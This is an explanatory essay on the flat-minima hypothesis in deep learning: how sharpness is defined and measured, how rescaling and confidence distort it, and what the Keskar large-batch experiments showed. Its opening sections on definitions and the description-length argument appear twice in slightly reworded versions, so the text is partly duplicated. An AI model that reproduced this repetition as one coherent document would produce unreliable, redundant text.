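# Sharpness and Generalization in Models Trained from Scratch and Models Fine-Tuned from Pre-Trained Weights

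## What is the flat-minima hypothesis?

The flat-minima hypothesis is, roughly, that a neural network generalizes better to data it wasn't trained on when its error on the training data rises only slowly as its weights change. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the idea in the 1990s, and it has since inspired several training methods and a long dispute about whether it is true.

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over the training examples. Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on them falls fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The batch size is the number of examples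 in the batch, and the learning rate sets the length of the step.

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. A large network has many minima, and two with the same training loss can perform differently on new data. Test error is a model's error on examples not used in training, and the generalization gap is its test error minus its training error.

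Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with weights from pre-training, an earlier and usually much larger round of training. The training regime is the choice between these two starting points. An in-distribution test uses new data from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data from a shifted source, such as sketches of objects for a network trained on photographs.

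Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and flatness is its opposite. The flat-minima hypothesis is that flatter minima generalize better. Researchers have defined flatness in different ways. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber meant the size of the connected region where the loss stays similar, whereas later authors looked at the highest loss in a small neighbourhood. Huang and Deng (2026) still treat the link between flatness and generalization as a subtle heuristic in their recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

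### Fewer bits

The older of the two classic arguments concerns how precisely the weights must be specified. A small rounding error spoils the fit at a sharp minimum but not at a flat one, so the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits. According to the principle of minimum description length, a model that takes fewer bits to describe tends to do better on new data because it can store less of the noise in its training sample. Flat minima should therefore generalize better than sharp ones.

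Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper of 1994 that preceded their better-known journal article of 1997, made this exact. They fixed a tolerable training error and drew a box around the weights, as large as possible, inside which every setting stays within that error. Half the box's edge along weight *i* is the tolerance Δw<sub>i</sub>, and the number of bits needed to describe the weights is

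B = Σ<sub>i</sub> −log Δw<sub>i</sub>.

With logarithms to base 2, a weight with a tolerance of 1/4 takes 2 bits to describe, and one with a tolerance of 1/1024 takes 10. A network of 1,000 weights would therefore take 2,000 bits at the first tolerance and 10,000 at the second. Besides a large box, the shortest expected description requires that, for a given volume, moving each weight to the edge of its tolerance change the output by the same amount.

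Their algorithm minimized the training error plus a multiple of B. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, ten ordinary networks had test error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the minimum the noise allows. Ten networks trained with the new method were at most 0.25 points above it. This is good evidence that the algorithm works but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because the method also shut down all but one of the network's hidden units. A smaller network might have done as well without a search for flat minima.

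Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stated the two assumptions that the argument needs. First, minima of the training error must lie close to weights that suit the underlying data source. Second, those good weights must not require high precision. The second assumption seems to me more fragile, because some tasks may require exact weights.

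## What is the flat-minima hypothesis?

The flat-minima hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that a neural network generalizes better to new data when its training error rises only slowly as its weights change. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the idea in the 1990s. It has since led to several training methods and a long dispute about whether it is true.

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over the training examples. Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on them falls fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step,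 and the learning rate sets the length of the step.

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. A large network has many minima, and two with the same training loss can perform differently on new data. A model's test error is its error on examples not used in training, and its generalization gap is its test error minus its training error.

Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with weights from pre-training, an earlier and usually much larger round of training. The training regime is the choice between these two starting points. An in-distribution test uses new data from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source, such as sketches of objects for a network trained on photographs.

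The flat-minima hypothesis is that flatter minima generalize better. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly perturbed, and flatness is the opposite. Researchers have defined flatness differently. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber meant the size of the connected region where the loss stays similar, whereas later authors looked at the highest loss in a small neighbourhood. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still treat the link between flatness and generalization as a subtle heuristic.

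### Fewer bits

The older of the two classic arguments is about how precisely the weights must be specified. Weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error makes the fit much worse. According to the principle of minimum description length, a model that takes fewer bits to describe tends to do better on new data, because it has less capacity to memorize chance features of its training sample. Flat minima should therefore generalize better.

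Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper of 1994 that preceded their better-known journal article of 1997, made this exact. They fixed a tolerable training error and drew a box around the weights, as large as possible, inside which every setting stays within that error. Half the box's edge along weight i is the tolerance Δwᵢ, and the number of bits needed to describe the weights is

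B = Σᵢ −log Δwᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, a weight with a tolerance of 1/4 takes 2 bits to describe, and a weight with a tolerance of 1/1024 takes 10. A network of 1,000 weights takes 2,000 bits at the first tolerance and 10,000 at the second. The shortest expected description requires both that the box formed by these tolerances be large and that, for a given volume, each weight disturb the output by the same amount when moved to the edge of its tolerance.

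Their algorithm minimized the training error plus a multiple of B. They tested it on a two-class problem with 200 training points and enough noise to make some test errors unavoidable. Ten ordinary networks exceeded the minimum possible error rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained with the new method exceeded it by at most 0.25 points. This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. The method also shut down all but one of the network's hidden units (its internal nodes), and a smaller network might have done as well with ordinary training.

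Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stated the two assumptions this argument needs. Minima of the training error must lie close to weights that suit the underlying data source, and those good weights must not themselves require high precision. The second assumption looks fragile, since some tasks may demand exact weights. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) built toy classification problems of this kind in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. When they tightened the boundary between the classes, sharpness could increase even though the networks still generalized perfectly.

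*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends the description-length principle to models with redundant weights, which include neural networks. The leading term in the description length then depends on degeneracy, which is roughly how much room the weights have to move with almost no effect on the loss, and not on the curvature at the minimum. A study that measures only curvature may therefore miss most of what allows a network to be described in few bits.

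### A shifted copy of the training loss

The other argument comes from a conceptual sketch in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016), which plots loss against a single weight. The test loss curve resembles the training loss curve but is shifted a little to one side because the test examples are a different sample. A network at the minimum of the training loss is therefore slightly away from the minimum of the test loss. This hardly raises the test loss if the minimum is wide, but raises it a lot if the minimum is narrow.

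Near a minimum w*, the loss is approximately L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², where h is the curvature (the second derivative). A sideways shift of s then raises the loss by ½hs². A shift of 0.1 raises it by 0.005 when h = 1 and by 0.5 when h = 100. For networks with many weights, *ZENITH* (2026) gives the corresponding bound that test loss exceeds training loss by at most half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared length of the shift.

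This picture depends on the assumptions that the test curve has the same shape and depth as the training curve, and that sharp and flat minima shift by similar amounts. If the minimum with curvature 100 moved by only 0.01, its penalty would also be 0.005, so its sharpness would add no penalty. A different sample could also tilt the curve instead of sliding it. If the tilt adds a slope of 0.1, the minimum with curvature 1 moves by 0.1, and the network again ends up 0.005 above it. The minimum with curvature 100 moves by only 0.001, and the excess is 0.00005, so the sharp minimum has the smaller penalty. With many weights, the penalty also depends on the direction of the shift, and the bound describes the worst case, in which the shift points along the steepest direction.

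In *Asymmetric Valleys*, He, Huang and Yuan (2019) tested for this shift with a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared the training and test losses along a random line through the solution, after removing the difference in height between the two curves' lowest points. The largest mismatch between the curves was 0.223, and sliding one of them sideways by 0.4 cut it to 0.0335. Other directions, networks and datasets gave similar results. These results support the idea that the two curves have similar shapes and are shifted sideways from each other. But a model's generalization gap can come from the height difference they removed as much as from a sideways shift.

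He and colleagues also found that the valleys are lopsided. At every solution they examined, in three networks on two datasets, the loss rose more than twice as steeply on one side as on the other along some direction. The formula ½hs² cannot represent this because it is symmetric. They proved, under a random-shift assumption, that a point somewhat towards the gentle side of a lopsided valley has lower expected test loss than the bottom, so position within a valley matters as well as its curvature.

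Researchers often extend the hypothesis to out-of-distribution tests, reasoning that a flat minimum should also withstand a larger shift. The argument for this extension is weaker. *ZENITH* argues that the training and test losses share curvature because their data come from the same source, which is not the case in an out-of-distribution test.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that flat minima generalize better may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

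The most modest claim is that, across a set of models, sharper ones tend to have larger generalization gaps. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with three optimizers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates), running each 64 times at a fixed learning rate. Among models trained with the same optimizer, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, using a sharpness measure that adjusts for the scale of the weights. It mostly did not hold across optimizers. Solutions from the newer optimizer Muon had less than half the sharpness of those from SGD or its variant Adam, but their generalization gap was not comparably smaller. When the learning rate decayed during training, as it usually does in practice, the predicted correlation did not appear. The correlation can therefore differ from one set of models to another.

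A stronger claim is that low sharpness is sufficient for a minimum to generalize. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give a counterexample in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on small fractions of datasets such as MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and compared them with networks trained on more of the data. Both kinds of network were at minima of the loss on the small training set. The networks trained on less data occupied far larger low-loss regions but generalized much worse. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the sharper networks had extra information and that ordinary training on the small set would never find them. Their result shows that flatness does not guarantee generalization across all minima, but flatter minima may still tend to generalize better among those that training actually reaches. When they varied the batch size instead of the amount of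 data, larger regions did go with higher test accuracy.

If flatness is necessary for generalization, no network generalizes well unless its minimum is flat. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) argues for a cautious version of this claim. Its experiments examined grokking, in which a network memorizes its training set and begins to generalize only much later. Sharpness fell steeply just as generalization began, and penalizing flat solutions delayed generalization in both image classifiers and pre-trained language models. Delaying generalization is weaker evidence than preventing it, and the paper calls flatness only "potentially" necessary. It rejects the claim that flatness is sufficient, because a flat network will still generalize poorly if its internal features do not represent the wider data. The evidence against necessity includes the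 sharp networks of Fan and colleagues, which performed better than flatter ones. Also, for many measures of sharpness, rescaling a network's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs.

The claim that matters most to practitioners is that lowering sharpness causes test error to fall. This idea motivated sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low throughout a small neighbourhood of the weights, but SAM could succeed for other reasons. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with SAM, data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to classifiers trained without them. The classifiers trained with these methods often generalized better and were often *sharper*, even by measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. If this result holds up, flatness can't fully explain why these methods work.

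In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) distinguish two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalization, which suggests a possible causal relation. The weak hypothesis is that the models with the lowest sharpness generalize well, but sharper ones may too.

They tested for correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 36 agreements and 9 disagreements give a tau of 0.6. The weak hypothesis can be true even when tau is low. For example, if the five flattest of fifty models also have the five lowest test errors, and the other forty-five show no pattern, tau is only about 0.18.

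### Signs and names

The flat-minima hypothesis predicts a positive correlation, meaning that sharper models have higher test error or a larger generalization gap. If the correlation is negative, the sharper models do better. Test error and the generalization gap can rank models differently, so it matters which one a study reports. For example, a model with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 10 points, while a model with 8% training error and 12% test error has a gap of only 4 points but makes more errors on the test set.

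Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for a different quantity, the test accuracy a network loses when it is trained with larger batches. A plainer name for this is the large-batch accuracy drop. With small batches, one of their small CIFAR-10 networks reached 99.89% training accuracy and 80.04% test accuracy, so the generalization gap between training and testing was about 20 points. With large batches, its test accuracy was 77.26%, so the large-batch accuracy drop was about 3 points.

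### Why the training regime matters

Much of the classic evidence comes from models that few developers now build. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the understanding of sharpness rested on fairly simple convolutional networks (an older design for images) trained from scratch on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, while fine-tuning was becoming the default for vision and language. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and describe large family trees of models adapted from other models. In a sample of 109,211 models, *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 90.1% back to 161 base models. Some of these descendants are compressed copies with no further training, so such counts somewhat overstate fine-tuning. But neither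 the description-length argument nor the shifted-loss picture depends on where the weights started, so if either is right in general, it should hold for fine-tuned models too.

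## How is sharpness measured, and what can distort the number?

Researchers measure sharpness either by computing the curvature of the loss at the trained weights or by perturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises.

Curvature measures use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. These two measures can rank two minima in opposite orders. For example, if one minimum has curvature 1 in each of 1,000 directions and another has curvature 100 in a single direction and none in the others, the first is flatter by the largest eigenvalue (1 against 100), but the second is flatter by the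 trace (100 against 1,000).

Perturbation measures need a radius ρ, which limits how far the weights may move. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as the largest rise in loss within that distance:

worst-case sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here w stands for the weights, L for the training loss, δ for the perturbation and ‖δ‖ for its length. Nobody can check every perturbation of a large network, so researchers search for the one that raises the loss most by changing the weights in steps that increase the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of an automatic search method were usually enough. A search that stops too early makes a minimum look flatter than it is.

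Average-case sharpness is the mean rise over random perturbations, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ for each weight:

average-case sharpness = mean of L(w + δ) − L(w), over random δ

The same ρ means different distances in these two definitions. In a network with a million weights, a random perturbation of this kind has a length of about 1,000ρ, whereas the worst-case perturbation has a length of at most ρ.

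### Small perturbations

For small perturbations, a Taylor expansion connects these measures to the Hessian H. If g is the gradient, the vector of slopes along each weight, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so only the last term matters. This term is largest when δ has length ρ and points along the most sharply curved direction, so worst-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ²λₘₐₓ. For random perturbations, the products δᵢδⱼ of two different weights' changes average to zero, and each δᵢ² averages to ρ². Average-case sharpness is therefore approximately ½ρ² times the trace.

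Many networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so the gradient can add as much as ρ‖g‖ to worst-case sharpness. Because this term scales with ρ and the curvature term scales with ρ², the gradient dominates when the radius is small. With a gradient of length 0.1, a largest curvature of 10 and a radius of 0.001, the gradient contributes up to 0.0001 and the curvature up to 0.000005. Worst-case sharpness for such a network mostly measures the steepness of the slope. Average-case sharpness avoids this problem because each perturbation is as likely as its opposite, so their gradient terms cancel.

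### One group of examples at a time

The worst perturbation for one training example may be harmless for another. To compute m-sharpness, researchers divide the training examples into groups of m, find the worst perturbation for each group separately, and average the results:

m-sharpness = mean over groups S of [max L_S(w + δ) − L_S(w)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

L_S is the loss on group S alone. Foret and colleagues introduced this variant and reported that it tracks the generalization gap better when m is small. It matches their parallel training setup, in which each processor perturbed the weights for its own share of the batch.

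Reducing m by splitting groups into smaller ones can't lower m-sharpness, because the worst direction is then found separately for each smaller group. It can also make the measure depend on the gradient again. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes a case with three training examples that share the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. If a single weight controls that probability, the slopes of the three individual losses are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which cancel on average. At a radius of 0.01, worst-case sharpness over the whole set is about 0.00001, while m-sharpness with m = 1 is about 0.0044, roughly 400 times larger. The effect is smaller in networks that fit every example almost perfectly, because the individual slopes are then close to zero too.

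### One function, two sharpnesses

The best-known objection to all these measures is that they depend on how a network's weights are scaled. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* raises this objection for networks with rectified units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so its test error stays the same even though its sharpness changes.

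The smallest case has one weight before the unit and one after it. If the network should output 1 when the input is 1, its loss (for positive w₁) is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and all of these minima represent the same function. At any of them the Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂² | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | w₁² |

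The Hessian's eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0, with the 0 in the direction of the curve of equally good minima. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are therefore both 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005 at (1, 1), but it raises the output to 2 and the loss to 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick works in general. Any minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large, and in deeper networks many eigenvalues can grow at once. The trick can also inflate worst-case sharpness. If one shrinks the first layer until its length equals ρ and enlarges the second to compensate, the neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input and usually fits badly. Measuring the volume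 of the low-loss region makes all minima look equally flat, because that volume is infinite around every minimum. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with one version of sharpness that restricts the search to a random subset of directions.

Training might never produce the awkwardly scaled copies. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. They conclude only that flatness needs a more careful definition. But there is evidence that scale also distorts comparisons between ordinary networks. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared networks that differed in weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly. Kendall's tau between sharpness and the generalization gap was −0.297 for plain worst-case sharpness and 0.534 for a version that corrects for scale.

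### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

That corrected version is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced. It lets each weight move in proportion to its own size:

adaptive sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with √(Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

At a minimum of the loss and for a small radius, this is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which each entry Hᵢⱼ is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight example, the diagonal entries become w₁²w₂² = 1 and the off-diagonal entries become 1 × w₁w₂ = 1. Every entry is therefore 1 at both minima, and the largest eigenvalue is 2. The two minima match because the same percentage changes in the weights have the same effect on the output at each. For example, raising both weights by 10% gives (1.1, 1.1) at one minimum and (11, 0.11) at the other, and the output is 1.21 either way.

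The same reasoning applies to any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function. A given percentage change has the same effect on the outputs whether it is applied to the original or the rescaled weights, so searching around either set of weights covers the same functions. Keskar and colleagues had already let larger weights move further, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the Keskar version only partly removes the dependence on scale.

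Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, had proposed another fix, which multiplies each layer's curvature by the size of its weights. The simplest form adds up √(‖W‖²h) over the layers, where ‖W‖² is the sum of a layer's squared weights and h is the sum of its diagonal Hessian entries. This also gives 2 at both minima of the example. It isn't enough for wider networks, because one can rescale a single unit's connections and leave the rest of its layer alone. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore refined the measure to allow a separate scale for each row and column of a weight matrix.

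Adaptive sharpness limits how far each weight can be perturbed in proportion to the weight's size, so a weight of exactly zero could never move. In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's allowed perturbation, which gives up some invariance for stability. The measure also corrects only for rescaling the weights, so other changes can alter it even when the function stays the same. Tsuzuku and colleagues consider splitting a unit into two identical halves whose outputs the network adds together. In the simplest case, two weights of ½ replace a single weight of 1. With the loss ½(output − 1)², the trace of the rescaled Hessian then falls from 1 to ½.

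Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, raise a similar difficulty. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the main rescalings possible in image transformers leave adaptive sharpness unchanged or nearly unchanged. But *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling. For example, a transformer uses the product of two weight matrices to determine which parts of its input to combine. Mixing the columns of the first matrix and undoing the mixing in the second leaves the product the same, but it can change adaptive sharpness because it adds weights together instead of multiplying each by a constant. The proposed remedy is to treat all weight settings that give the same function as a single point and to measure curvature between such points.

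### Confidence that looks like flatness

A classifier can also become flatter by growing more confident. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Doubling all the logits changes no prediction, but it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. If every training example is already classified correctly, the loss and its sensitivity to the weights both fall towards zero.

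Consider a two-class classifier with one weight w and one training example, on which the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). The prediction is correct for every positive w. Changing w by up to 10% can raise the loss by 0.026 when w = 2 but by only 0.000078 when w = 10. The second classifier is therefore over 300 times flatter by adaptive sharpness, although its predicted class and error rate are the same. Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this difference because the larger weight changes the function by changing the probabilities it outputs.

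Tsuzuku and colleagues responded by dividing the logits by their spread before computing the loss. For an example with K logits z₁ to z_K and mean z̄, the normalized logits are

zᵢ / √((1/K) Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²)

Dividing the logits (4, 1, 1) by their standard deviation, √2, gives about (2.83, 0.71, 0.71). The more confident logits (8, 2, 2) give the same result, so a model no longer measures as flatter just because it is more confident.

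Tsuzuku and colleagues call this normalized loss heuristic, and it has side effects. With two classes, the normalized logits always differ by exactly 2, so the loss changes only when a prediction flips. With more classes, weights that minimize the original loss usually don't minimize the normalized one, and the gradient term can reappear in worst-case sharpness.

### Recent repairs and doubts

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for a measure of sharpness that doesn't depend on how a network is parameterized. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) compares the Hessian H with the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Its measure is the trace of G⁻¹H. At a minimum, rewriting the weights in new coordinates multiplies G and H by the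 same factors, which cancel in the trace and leave its value unchanged.

The cancellation requires G to have an inverse, but G has none because the rescalings in the original objection change the weights without changing the predictions, and G is zero along those directions. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that a metric based on the model's behaviour is singular for this reason. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of G and add a small constant before dividing, and they acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant.

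The experiments give little reason to prefer the new measure. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the batch size, the new measure was always about 500 times the plain trace on MNIST and 430 to 480 times the plain trace on CIFAR-10, so both gave the same ranking of the networks. The rankings differed when the optimizer changed. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Adam were flatter than those trained with SGD by the new measure but sharper by the plain trace. They were also slightly less accurate (79.4% against 80.3%), so only the plain trace result fits the flat-minima hypothesis. A learning rate of 0.1 gave the lowest sharpness on CIFAR-10 but also the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their printed generalization bound also has sharpness in the denominator, which makes it weaker for flatter minima, the opposite of what they write in the text.

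*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead divides the eigenvalues by their sum and measures how unevenly they are distributed. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues become 1 and 0 at both minima, so both get the same score. This invariance holds for each layer separately and only approximately for transformers. Because the measure ignores the total amount of curvature, a minimum with curvature 100 in every direction gets the same score as one with curvature 1 in every direction. It therefore differs considerably from the original idea of sharpness as how much the loss rises.

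*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead considers sharpness together with the size of the weights, because rescalings that lower one often raise the other. The combined score is more robust to rescaling but not invariant to it. For example, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises both the sum of squared weights and the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01.

Opazo's paper concerns relative flatness, which Mason-Williams and colleagues used to compare training methods. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature of a layer by the size of its weights. For the last layer, some researchers replace the exact quantity with an upper bound that is easier to compute and includes the sum of the layer's squared weights. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes no probability. Suppose three classes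 have weights 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, so the squares sum to 2. Adding 10 to each weight gives 11, 10 and 9, whose squares sum to 302, so the bound is 151 times larger for the same predictions. Adaptive sharpness has the same weakness. In this example, with a feature value of 1, the trace of the rescaled Hessian rises from about 0.3 to 52.

Opazo corrects for this by subtracting the average of the classes' weights from each class's weights before computing the bound. In five image classifiers as they were stored, the uncorrected bound was at first 10 to 12% higher than the corrected one, and weight decay then reduced the excess. The distortion is larger under the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero, which doubles the bound on average.

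This matters for the claim that flatness is necessary for generalization, because Han and colleagues delayed generalization by using the uncorrected bound as a training penalty. Shifting all of a network's class weights together can increase that bound. Opazo tested 45 pairs of models that made identical predictions but had class weights that differed by a deliberately large shift. After a single training step with the uncorrected penalty, the predictions no longer matched in any pair, while the corrected penalty kept them matched. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected penalty lowered test accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy recovered after the penalty was removed, but the networks did not consistently memorize first and generalize later. Opazo concludes that these experiments leave open whether relative flatness is necessary for generalization, so the evidence from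 Han and colleagues is weaker than it first appeared.

### Comparing two rankings

Once each model has a sharpness value, researchers usually compare the ranking by sharpness with the ranking by test error or generalization gap, using Kendall's tau (the share of pairs ranked alike minus the share ranked oppositely). Take four models:

| Model | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% |
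| B | 2 | 7% |
| C | 3 | 6% |
| D | 4 | 9% |

The four models make six pairs. The sharper model also has the higher error in every pair except B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Four models are far too few to conclude anything, because a tau at least this high would turn up one time in six even if sharpness had nothing to do with error.

Tau uses only the models' rank order, so it would be the same if D's error were 90%. It also depends on which models the researchers pool. If the errors of A, B, C and D were 8%, 9%, 5% and 6%, the sharper model would have the higher error in both the A and B pair and the C and D pair, but tau for all four would be −0.33. This can happen if A and B share one training recipe and C and D share another.

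### Choices that can change the result

Two studies of the same networks can reach different conclusions because of decisions that they may mention only in an appendix:

- Radius. A minimum that is flat at its centre may have steep walls further out. If the loss rises as ½δ² + 100δ⁴ around one minimum and as 2δ² around another, the first is flatter at a distance of 0.01 and much sharper at 0.5.
- Norm. Researchers may limit the overall length of the perturbation or the change in each weight separately. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case rise of about 0.011 under the first rule and 0.022 under the second. The gap grows with the number of weights, because changing a million weights by ρ each moves the network a distance of 1,000ρ.
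- Group size m. Smaller groups give higher values and a larger role to the gradients of individual examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly used m = 256.
- Data. Different examples, or altered copies of the same ones, produce a different loss surface. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured every model in a comparison on the same unaltered training images, even if training had used altered ones, and did not compare different architectures with each other.
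- Normalization. Studies differ in whether they scale perturbations by individual weights or by larger blocks, and in whether they normalize the logits. Names are not a safe guide. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), "adaptive sharpness" is a summary designed to depend less on a single radius, not the measure of Kwon and colleagues.
- Distance from a minimum. Networks that stop training at different points have different gradients. In one set of experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only models with at most 1% training error so that worst-case sharpness would mainly reflect curvature.

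Whether worst-case or average-case sharpness is the better measure may depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a simple linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight example. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. Both measures are 1 for the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), but for (½, ½, ½, ½) the average-case measure is 2 and the worst-case measure is ½. In this model, the average-case measure is the better guide to test error if the true relationship depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends about equally on many. For large networks trained on real images or text, nobody yet knows which property of the data should determine the choice of measure.

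## What did the large-batch experiments of Keskar and colleagues show?

Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work of a single step, each computing the gradient on its own part of the batch. By 2016, practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way often did worse on test data even when they fitted the training data equally well. Keskar and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy in six networks and found that the large-batch solutions were also much sharper. They concluded that the sharpness caused the drop. Later experiments of the same kind have mostly reproduced the correlation, but the causal claim has much weaker support, and some of the best evidence against it is in the appendix to Keskar and colleagues' paper.

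### Six networks and two batch sizes

F1 and F2 were fully connected networks. F1 classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, and F2 sorted speech data from the TIMIT dataset into 1,973 classes. The other four were convolutional networks. C1 (shallow) and C2 (deep) classified CIFAR-10 images, and C3 and C4 used the same two designs on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes.

Keskar and colleagues trained each network with Adam from five random starting points, using either batches of 256 examples or batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR). They trained without a time limit until the loss stopped improving.

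Their measure is a form of worst-case sharpness in which each weight has its own limit:

sharpness = 100 × [max L(w + δ) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)], over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1)

The table gives average results for ε = 0.001.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205.1 |
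| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 310.6 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707.2 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925.3 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 258.8 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 421.8 |

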